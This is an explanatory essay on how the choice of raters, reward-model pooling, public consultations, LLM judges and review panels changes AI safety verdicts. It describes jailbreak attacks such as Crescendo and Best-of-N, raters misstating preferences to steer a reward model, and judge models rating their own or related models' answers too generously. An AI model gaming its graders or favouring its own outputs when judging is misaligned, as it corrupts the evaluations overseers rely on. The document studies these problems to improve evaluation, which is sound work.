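A reward model trained only on pooled choices can't distinguish a slight preference for the cautious reply shared by every rater from a sharp disagreement between two groups. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information "hidden context" and prove that a standard reward model trained on such choices ranks replies by Borda count. This score from voting theory is the average share of choices a reply wins against the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who compare every pair equally often.

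With two replies, the Borda winner is the one that most raters prefer, but adding a third reply can change the result. Suppose the raters also see a copy of the frank reply with a spelling mistake, and 60% of them rank the cautious reply first, the frank one second and the misspelt one last. The other 40% rank the frank reply first, the misspelt one second and the cautious one last. If a reply gets two points for each first place and one for each second, the frank reply now wins, with an average of 1.4 points to the cautious reply's 1.2.

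| Reply | Against cautious | Against frank | Against misspelt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Frank | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Misspelt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The frank reply now earns the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer the cautious reply to the frank one. Without the misspelt copy, the cautious reply would earn the highest reward. Near-copies are common because developers usually have the model write several answers to the same prompt. Whoever decides which answers raters compare can therefore change what the chatbot learns, even if the raters stay the same.

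Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that raters can gain by lying about their preferences. In this example, the 60% could pretend to prefer the misspelt reply to the frank one. The frank reply's average would fall to 40% and the cautious reply would win with 60%. Paid raters who judge one pair at a time seldom know enough to try this, and odd answers may cost them money. The risk is more realistic when a developer collects feedback from the public and an organised group wants to influence the chatbot.

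Pooling also ignores how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of federal aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most users a little time but can leave poorer students without the money they need for college.

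In a hypothetical case, 80% of users lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 50 points. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 9.2 points on average, but users choose the response that mentions it only 20% of the time. If the chatbot was equally likely to mention or omit the grant before training, and β is 0.1, the trained chatbot would mention it in about one conversation in a million.

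Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited data, no method can always tell from raters' choices alone which reply has the higher average benefit. They also proved that the reward model does rank replies by average benefit if raters differ only through random noise that affects every reply in the same way. Pooling raters' choices is therefore fairly safe when raters are merely inconsistent, but much less safe when they belong to groups that want different things.

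Hidden context can come from the instructions as well as from the raters. In Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, some raters were told to choose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful reply for 52.4% of the prompts, and the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7%. The combined model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1%, because a jailbroken reply often looks more helpful than a refusal.

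The harmlessness model did no better than guessing when picking the more helpful reply to an ordinary prompt, so using it alone wasn't a solution. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimated a range of possible rewards for each reply. The ranges were wider when the two sets of labels were mixed, which gives whoever chooses the raters a way to detect hidden disagreement even if nobody recorded which instructions each rater followed.

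### What a representative pool can still lose

It might seem that recruiting raters who exactly mirror the users would solve the problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that it can't guarantee a good result. They define a training method's distortion as the worst case, over all possible populations of users, of this ratio:

best achievable average benefit / average benefit from the trained model

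A distortion of 1 means that the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 2 means that it can lose half the benefit. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user values every reply somewhere between 0 and 1 and makes choices by their own Bradley–Terry formula. A number k describes how reliably people choose what they value more. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the β that keeps a chatbot near its starting point.) If each user makes one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

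(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

When k is 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. The limit is then about 2.5.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose 2% of users value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 98% value the special reply at 0 and each of the others at about 0.008. The small group nearly always picks the special reply, while the large group chooses almost at random, with a slight lean against it. These effects cancel out, so users split 50–50 on every pair of replies. Yet the special reply is worth 0.02 to the average user, and each of the others only about 0.008. A training method will probably miss the special reply because there are many replies to choose from and nothing in the data distinguishes it.

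Standard RLHF can do worse than this limit. When k is large, its distortion is at least about k if training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. This happens because one set of rewards can't fit the choices of a divided population, so the reward model fits the pairs that raters compared most often and can rank the replies in rarer pairs in the wrong order. If the penalty then restricts the chatbot to replies from those rarer pairs, the chatbot may pick the worse reply.

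Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the best possible limit. It looks for a mix of replies that would win at least half of its comparisons with any other permitted mix.

Gölz and colleagues constructed these worst cases on purpose, and nobody has measured k for the users of a real chatbot, so the results don't show how much benefit RLHF typically loses. Average benefit is also a debatable goal, since it lets a few people with very strong preferences outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. Even so, a developer can't defend a chatbot's behaviour just by showing that its raters were representative, because the method of pooling their choices matters too.

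Dividing users into groups can recover some of the loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, trained a system that could give different groups different choices and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off group, the best single option was worth on average 1.08 times what the system delivered, compared with 1.28 times what Nash learning delivered.

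### Training a separate model on each group's ratings

The antibiotics example concerns one closely balanced pair of replies, whereas Ali and colleagues measured the average effect over many prompts. Their 1,095 participants each rated five prompt-answer pairs on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in all. A model without safety filtering wrote the answers and was sometimes instructed, for example, to answer as a believer in patriarchy. On average about three people rated each pair, and their scores differed about 85% of the time.

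Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train copies of seven open models, each on ratings from a single group, and used the same number of ratings from each group they compared. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether each answer showed emotional awareness. The table gives the average differences between the trained models, in percentage points.

| Whose ratings trained the models | Difference in the models' answers |
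|---|---|
| Liberals rather than conservatives | 5.0 points more emotional awareness |
| White rather than Black participants | 4.7 points more emotional awareness |
| Women rather than men | 3.4 points less toxicity |

The differences were statistically significant, but they didn't carry over to other qualities. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, made no clear difference to emotional awareness.

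The researchers also varied how they recorded and combined the ratings. This table shows how much each version reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Training data | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, every rating kept | 24.2 points |
| Three-point scale, every rating kept | 22.5 points |
| Two-point scale, every rating kept | 19.8 points |
| Five-point scale, average rating per answer | 22.9 points |
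| Five-point scale, majority vote | 15.8 points |
| Five-point scale, one rater's score | 14.6 points |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | 3.9 points |

Ali and colleagues conclude that these technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of group. They report that five-point scales worked 22% better than two-point ones, and that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. But those figures are relative. In absolute terms, the scale made a difference of 4.4 percentage points, about the same as the choice of group. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made a larger difference of 8.4 points.

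The training algorithm also made a large difference. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and GRPO by only 2.0.

Ali and colleagues suggest that majority voting did badly because it suppresses minority views, but the way ties were broken may be a simpler explanation. Three people using a five-point scale often give three different scores, and the researchers broke these ties at random, so many of the "majority" labels were one rater's opinion. That would explain why majority voting did about as well as using a single rater's score. The unanimous ratings probably did worst because raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the answers, which left little data. Either way, whoever appoints the raters would do better to keep the individual ratings or average them than to reduce three opinions to one vote.

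The group results have several limits:

- All the prompts concerned gender. Groups may differ less, or in other ways, on medical or coding questions.
- The models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and all were versions without the usual safeguards. Frontier models are much larger and go through more stages of training.
- Some groups were small. The 138 Black participants could supply at most 690 ratings of each quality.
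- One model did the scoring. Two human experts checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 85%.

The choice of scorer makes the results for emotional awareness especially hard to interpret. Conservative and Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for it than liberal and White participants did, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps raters who give high marks to most answers provide less guidance about which ones are better. Or GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to the judgments of the liberal and White participants. The models differed, but the experiment didn't test which one members of each group preferred, so it can't show which model suited which group.

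These comparisons are also more extreme than most real decisions about a rater pool, since few developers have to choose between hiring only women and hiring only men. If the effect is proportional, increasing the share of women from 50% to 60% would reduce toxicity by about 0.3 points. That average change is small, but it could include a few prompts where the chatbot's usual reply flips.

### Asking the public about the rules

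Developers can ask the public what the rules should be instead of asking raters to compare replies. An early attempt was Collective Constitutional AI, which supplied Buyl and colleagues' 21 principles. Anthropic ran it in 2023 with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. The roughly 1,000 Americans who took part resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers kept the proposals that won broad support in a vote, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles.

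The public's list of principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half, but put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained a model on each list and found the two models about equally good at language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories.

The public influenced the model because Anthropic trained it on the public's list of principles. But another model, rather than the participants, applied those principles to judge the replies, so how conflicts between principles were resolved depended on that second model. Requiring broad support also removed many of the statements that divided people, and those might have helped settle the closest cases.

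In early 2025 OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec. The company changed parts of the Spec in response to the disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80%, says that participants came originally from more than 50 countries, and mentions new guidelines on political content.

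The 80% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have agreed with the Model Spec by chance. The survey also averaged no more than about 20 people per country of origin, who could reveal objections that the company's staff hadn't considered but were too few to establish what people in any one country think.

According to the Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the objections into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI therefore remained the scorer in Hart's sense, with the participants as advisers. But it released the survey data, so outsiders can look for objections it passed over.

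Even a rule the public wrote affects a chatbot only when someone applies it in training. A developer could consult 1,000 people about how cautious medical advice should be, adopt their wording, and then get most of its labels from group A. If the wording doesn't settle the antibiotics question, group A's raters will largely decide how the chatbot answers it.

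## Using an AI model as the judge

A judge model can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon, so developers use judge models to label training data, score safety tests and decide whether a red team's attack worked. Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot helps with harmful requests. To set up a judge, it has to decide:

1. which model does the judging, and which version of it
2. what prompt the judge gets, and how much of the conversation it sees
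3. what rubric it applies, such as whether harmful instructions followed by a warning count as help
4. where the threshold lies, such as whether partial help counts as a failure
5. whose labels the developer checks the judge against, and how closely the judge has to match them.

Each of these is part of appointing the evaluator, because another reasonable choice can produce a different verdict on the same answers.

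### How the model, threshold and prompt change the rate

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two candidate judges before choosing one for a study of attacks on chatbots. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 received the same prompt and gave the same label to 83.7% of 190 conversation turns. But GPT-4o found full compliance with the harmful request in 23 turns (12.1%), and GPT-5.2 in only 9 (4.7%). In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o found it and GPT-5.2 did not, so scoring more conversations would not have evened them out.

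The researchers chose GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o because it labelled fewer answers as compliance, and because GPT-4o was already writing the attacks and was one of the models under test. They then labelled a sample of answers themselves and agreed with only 58% of GPT-5.2's "compliance" labels, so by their standard even GPT-5.2 found too much compliance. Their own standard wasn't firm either, since two people who labelled the same 50 answers agreed only moderately about full compliance (0.56 after correcting for chance).

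For some attacks, the threshold for counting a success mattered more than the model. In the Crescendo attack, a conversation starts innocently and becomes more harmful step by step. The attack succeeded in 28.5% of runs when only full compliance counted, and in 72.6% when partial compliance counted too. For direct requests in plain text, the two rates were 3.1% and 4.4%.

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) varied only the judge's prompt, keeping the judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the definition of harm fixed. The judge scored six models' answers to 400 harmful requests under 12 versions of the prompt. It marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the version. Some of the differences in wording look trivial. Prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" generally found more harm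 than prompts that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", although the prompts also differed in other words.

Copyright requests accounted for most of the movement. They made up a quarter of the requests, and their harmful share moved by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 or less in every other category. The wording can also matter in other categories. For chemical and biological requests, the harmful share moved by only 4.3 points, but it averaged 5.5%, so the relative change was large.

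### When a different scorer reverses a comparison

A judge that is too harsh does less damage if it is equally harsh on every model, because the safest model still ranks as the safest. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where this failed. A jailbreaking study scored its attack on two Claude models, first with a rule-based judge and then with ChatGPT. The table shows the attack's success rate according to each judge.

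| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Haiku looks safer in the first row and Sonnet in the second. A reversal like this can happen when a judge makes different mistakes on different models:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes flagged + (1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly flagged

Suppose attacks on two models each succeed half the time. On the first model's answers, the judge flags 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On the second model's answers, it flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, which gives 60%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the second model looks much less safe. A developer should therefore check both kinds of error separately for every model it compares.

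Comparisons are often more reliable than this when the same model produced both sets of answers. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares attacks on the same models under two test conditions. Four judges rescored the stored answers for the main comparisons and all agreed on which condition had the lower success rate, but the rates varied by judge. In one test, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 32% according to one judge and from 68% to 21% according to a stricter one.

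### Judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers ran five common attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, flagged the answers that looked harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers rated 2,370 themselves, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz rated the rest. Only 22% of the answers were rated 3 or more, the threshold for counting as harmful, so StrongREJECT was wrong about the other 78%.

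Four other safety judges then scored the answers. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Guessing would score 50% on an even mix of harmful and harmless answers. For undisguised requests, one judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

The paper gives three causes:

- Attacks can produce garbled or unusual text, unlike the harmful answers that the judges learned to recognise.
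- Each model has its own style, so a judge that works on one model's answers may fail on another's.
- Some subjects are harder to judge. Subtle propaganda, for instance, is harder to recognise than explicit violence.

The judge's mistakes also make some attacks look more effective than they are. The Best-of-N attack generates up to 10,000 answers, stopping when the judge flags one as harmful. With that many attempts, the judge may eventually flag a harmless answer by mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most effective attack, but it came last after the researchers accounted for these false alarms.

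The near-chance figures come from a harder test than ordinary use, because StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals and the judges were tested only on the responses it flagged. The four judges were also older, specialised models. In *MUSE*, GPT-5.2's estimated accuracy on full compliance was 98% for the normal mix of turns, though most of those turns were easy. An appointer should ask for a judge's accuracy on hard cases as well as its overall accuracy, because the choice of judge matters in the hard cases.

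### What agreement with clinicians shows

The best evidence for judge models comes from mental health. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had a model play users with conditions such as psychosis, mania and depression. It held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and a judge model scored the chatbots' replies for risk. The researchers also collected 488 ratings of single turns from 27 clinicians. The judge's scores correlated with an individual clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' scores correlated at only 0.41. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

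This is a good result for the judge. Suppose that each clinician's rating combines a view that all clinicians share with some independent personal variation. The average of two clinicians' ratings would then correlate with a third clinician's at:

0.41 × √(2 / (1 + 0.41)) ≈ 0.49

The judge therefore predicted a clinician's rating about as well as the average of two other clinicians did, and it could rate all 810 conversations without fatigue.

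A judge can agree with clinicians more often than they agree with one another and still not apply the right standard. Suppose 60% of clinicians would fail any reply that doesn't remind the user they are talking to an AI, and the other 40% would pass it. A judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a randomly chosen clinician 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen clinicians agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Yet the minority's view never affects the judge's verdicts. In practice, the three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot answers disagreed about this kind of reminder.

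Correlation also doesn't measure how severe a judge is. If the judge added two points to every risk score, its correlation with the clinicians would still be 0.49, but many more chatbots could fail.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that judge models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored whole conversations very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. They conclude that the choice of judge hardly mattered, which seems right for ranking conversations by risk. But two models can agree because they learned from similar text, so their agreement is weak evidence that a patient or a third clinician would accept their shared standard.

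### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge may also mark its own answers, or those of related models, too generously. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

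The judges couldn't see the names in the main test. Showing them the names reduced the bias only slightly, and removing the rubric left it about the same.

A model may prefer its own answers because it writes and judges by the same standard. A doctor who thinks every answer should cite a guideline will cite one, and will give other people credit for doing the same. If so, self-preference is partly a disagreement about what makes a good answer. Ansari and colleagues have not finished their check against physicians' rankings, so nobody yet knows whether the models overrated their own answers or the other judges underrated them.

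Some self-preference, however, is plainly a mistake. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether code would pass particular tests, a question with a correct answer. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say that its own failing code would pass as it was for an unrelated model's failing code. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, so these errors were rare. On HealthBench, where more depends on opinion, self-preference moved models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about emergency referrals were among the most vulnerable to it.

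Self-preference bias is not universal, and earlier studies probably exaggerated it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly at all in some older Claude models, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. They therefore measured how often the judge chose another model's equally wrong answer and subtracted that rate. After this correction, about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. In one test, Gemma 2 9B's apparent self-preference fell from 43.5% to 22.9%, which is still substantial.

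### A developer's model grading its next model

A developer may use its current model to judge the next one, so the judge scores answers from a close relation of itself. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied a similar situation with four families of open models. No judge scored its own output, but answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in the other three. Judges tended to favour text that they found easy to predict, and this accounted statistically for about 61% of the family effect. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers seven languages, also found that most judges rated related models more favourably than people and unrelated judges did.

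Some of this bias may cancel out when the developer checks whether the new model is safer than the old one, because both models belong to the judge's family. It doesn't cancel out when the developer compares the new model with a competitor's or with a fixed pass mark.

The judge may also share the new model's blind spots. If both models tend to miss that a painkiller is dangerous with alcohol, the judge won't mark the new model down for leaving out the warning. The developer may also have used the old model to rate answers during training, as in Constitutional AI. If so, the developer trained the new model to get high ratings from the judge that later tests it, and a higher score may show only that the training worked.

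Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the judge favored models from its own developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk score of the nine chatbots, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, but Anthropic models had played the users and judged the replies. When the researchers repeated Claude's test with an OpenAI model in both roles, its score rose to 1.9. They note that this was still lower than the runner-up's 3.02, but that score came from the Anthropic judge. The runner-up was OpenAI's GPT-5, and an OpenAI judge might have given it a lower score. A fair test would have both judges score both chatbots.

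### Choosing and checking the judges

An appointer can reduce these problems by using judges from several makers and leaving out any judge from the tested model's family. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the mix of judges from an even balance of families altered 18.5% of the head-to-head results. Extra judges also don't help much if they make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when the other judges were all wrong about an answer, the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time.

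The appointer should fix the exact prompt, model version and threshold before seeing any results, and publish all three. Otherwise a developer could try 12 prompts and report only the most flattering result. Zhang suggests reporting the range of results across several wordings of the prompt, which would show readers how much the results depend on the wording.

People should check the answers that the judges disagree on and those that fall close to the threshold. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because the judges can all agree and still be wrong.

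### Correcting a rate for known errors

Human labels can also correct the overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs two figures from a sample that people have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it clears. Then:

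corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of a chatbot's 2,000 answers as harmful. People label another 400 answers and find 200 harmful and 200 harmless. The judge flagged 180 of the harmful ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90, and cleared 184 of the harmless ones, so its specificity is 0.92. The corrected rate is:

(0.12 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.82 ≈ 4.9%

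More than half of the judge's flags were false alarms. If the developer's limit is 5%, the chatbot fails on the raw rate and narrowly passes on the corrected one. But 400 labels are too few to tell whether it meets the limit, because Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 9%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, so if the developer labels more answers, most of them should be harmless ones.

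The correction works badly with a poor judge. If a judge is right about only 57% of an even mix of harmful and harmless answers, the formula's denominator is 0.14, which makes any error in the numerator about seven times larger. The formula also can't correct a report of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge that flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with transaction agents. A judge that misses most failures can report 0% whether there are few failures or many, and only human checks can show which is the case.

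The judge's error rates also have to be the same in the labelled sample as in the full set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges making this assumption when it uses 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing one set of labels for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. The two Claude models give reason to doubt that assumption, so a developer should label a separate sample for each model.

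Finally, the formula treats the human labels as the truth. Suppose a stricter group labels its own sample of the chatbot's answers and counts more of them as harmful. Measured against its labels, the judge might have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96. The judge still flags 12% of the 2,000 answers, but the corrected rate is now 10.5%, so the chatbot fails.

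## Testing whether other evaluators would reach a different verdict

Whoever appoints the evaluators normally sees only one group's verdict and has to guess whether another qualified group would have reversed it. They could measure the evaluator effect instead of guessing. This requires at least two evaluators to judge the same items, and the same person to judge a few items twice.

### Having every evaluator judge the same items

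In a crossed design, every evaluator judges every item. If three clinicians all score the same 200 chatbot answers, each score breaks down as:

score = overall average + item + evaluator + interaction + error

The item term is how good the group as a whole judges the answer to be, and the evaluator term is how generous one clinician is across all the answers. The interaction is a clinician's particular reaction to a particular answer, such as when someone who insists on a reminder that the user is talking to an AI gives a low mark to an answer without one. Error is how much the score changes when the same clinician scores the same answer again. The evaluator effect consists of the evaluator and interaction terms. It excludes error because that variation would occur even if the clinician stayed the same.

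Two averages are enough to estimate the variance that comes from who is judging:

variance due to evaluators = ½ × average squared gap between two evaluators on the same item − ½ × average squared gap between one evaluator's two scores for the same item

If two clinicians' scores for an answer have an average squared gap of 2.0, and one clinician's repeated scores for it have an average squared gap of 0.8, differences between clinicians account for 60% of the disagreement. Half of each gap is the variance, so the total variance is 1.0, and 0.4 of it comes from clinicians scoring the same answer inconsistently. The remaining 0.6 comes from changing the clinician.

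The repeated scores matter because two very different panels can have the same reliability. The figures in this table are invented.

| Share of the variance | Panel with firm but different standards | Panel of inconsistent raters |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20% | 20% |
| Evaluators | 10% | 10% |
| Interaction | 60% | 10% |
| Error | 10% | 60% |
| ICC for a single rater | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correlation between one rater's first and second scores | 0.89 | 0.33 |

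More training would mainly help inconsistent raters, but evaluators often skip the repeat tests that would show whether their raters are inconsistent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its expert red teams usually tested each scenario only once.

Comparing panels that judged different systems can't isolate the effect of the choice of panel. Suppose one panel passes 90% of chatbot X's answers and another passes 70% of chatbot Y's. Chatbot X may be safer, its panel may be more lenient, or both. Gujarat's regulator could compare auditors who visited different factories because the researchers had assigned hundreds of factories at random, but a developer usually has one new model to test.

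### How panel size affects the verdict

Suppose that 60% of all qualified evaluators would pass a system and 40% would reject it. A panel of five drawn at random rejects it if three or more members are from the 40%:

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

The table gives this figure for other panel sizes, along with the chance that two separately drawn panels reach opposite verdicts.

| Members | Random panel rejects the system | Two random panels disagree |
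|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 48% |
| 5 | 32% | 43% |
| 15 | 21% | 34% |
| 101 | 2% | 4% |

A panel of five is therefore not much better than a single evaluator at finding the majority view when opinion is this divided. A panel of fifteen is better, but it still reaches the minority's verdict about one time in five.

These figures assume that nobody picks the members for their views. An appointer who knows the views of 20 candidates, 12 in favour and eight against, can get either verdict from a panel of five by choosing five people from one side. A panel of 15 doesn't prevent this, because the appointer can seat all eight opponents with seven supporters and get a rejection by one vote. A panel of 15 drawn at random from the same 20 people would reject the system only about 5% of the time. An appointer who can only guess the candidates' views can still usually get the verdict they want if the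 guesses are good. If each of five chosen members is 80% likely to pass the system, the panel passes it 94% of the time.

Averaging scores raises similar issues. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters' scores when a single rater's reliability is R:

reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

The three psychiatrists' single-rater ICC for correctness was about 0.2. At that level, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4 ≈ 0.43. Reaching 0.8 takes 16 raters (3.2 / 4 = 0.8), which is more psychiatrists than most developers hire to score every answer.

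The formula treats the raters as random draws from one pool, so it can't reveal a bias that the whole pool shares.

Averaging can also hide disagreement among evaluators, as with the AI Safety Index's letter grades. Suppose 60% of psychiatrists give an answer 4 out of 5 because it refers the user to a doctor, and 40% give it 2 because it never mentions that it comes from an AI. The answer averages 3.2, so it passes if the pass mark is 3. Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average more precise but wouldn't reveal that 40% of them would fail the answer.

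### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submitted papers to two separate committees to test whether they would reach the same decisions. The reviewers judge papers rather than AI systems, but they apply open-ended criteria such as novelty and importance.

In 2014, the two committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the experiment, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second experiment, held in 2021, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35%, so alpha was about 0.34. In both years, each committee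 rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

In 2021 the two sets of committees accepted similar numbers of papers, 206 and 195, but disagreed about which ones to accept. Equally lenient physicians on HealthBench can disagree in the same way. Agreement within one committee was also not a reliable guide to the other's decision, since for 24 papers both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Anyone who saw only one of those committees would probably have thought the paper was an easy case.

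The result most relevant to safety is that the committees rarely flagged the same papers for ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The committees agreed on about 96% of papers, but alpha was about 0.11. Flagging a paper was a request for a closer look, not a final ruling, so reviewers may have done it casually. Even so, a developer that relies on one small panel to spot rare ethical problems should expect another panel to produce a very different list.

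After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about papers on which the two committees had disagreed. They received feedback on 99 of these 203 papers. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said the paper was borderline. In 45% the reviewer stood by their own committee, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. Some disagreements had a clearer cause, such as an incorrect proof that only one committee had noticed. If the papers that senior reviewers had marked as close calls are counted as agreements, the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%.

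Cortes and Lawrence also divided the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts. Differences between papers accounted for 1.28, differences in reviewers' general generosity for 0.24, and everything else for 1.27. After correcting for generosity, about half of the remaining variance came from how individual reviewers scored particular papers. Cortes and Lawrence describe this half as subjective. But each reviewer scored a paper only once, so this half combines the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper with error, and some of it may be carelessness.

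The experiment also tests the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single reviewer's reliability is 0.50, the average scores of two committees of three should correlate at 0.75. The actual correlation in 2014 was 0.55. It may have been lower because reviewers on the same committee influence one another and so supply fewer than three independent opinions. In 2021, discussion barely increased agreement between committees, whose initial scores correlated at 0.575 and final scores at 0.586. An appointer should therefore treat the number of raters given by the formula as a minimum.

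The committees could have agreed perfectly and still been wrong. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between reviewers' scores for the papers accepted in 2014 and those papers' later citation counts, although citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

### Twenty-nine analyses of one dataset

Evaluators who receive the same evidence still have to decide how to analyse it. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same football records, covering 2,053 players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams commented on one another's methods before submitting their final analyses, which should have brought their results closer together.

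The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, so the answer a client got from hiring one team would have depended on which team it was.

The range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. Twenty-four of the 29 estimates lay between 1.0 and 1.5, and the team that reported 2.93 gave a confidence interval from 0.11 to about 79. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Much of the split between "yes" and "no" came from similar estimates falling on different sides of the significance threshold. A safety evaluator who must turn a range of evidence into "low" or "moderate" risk faces the same difficulty.

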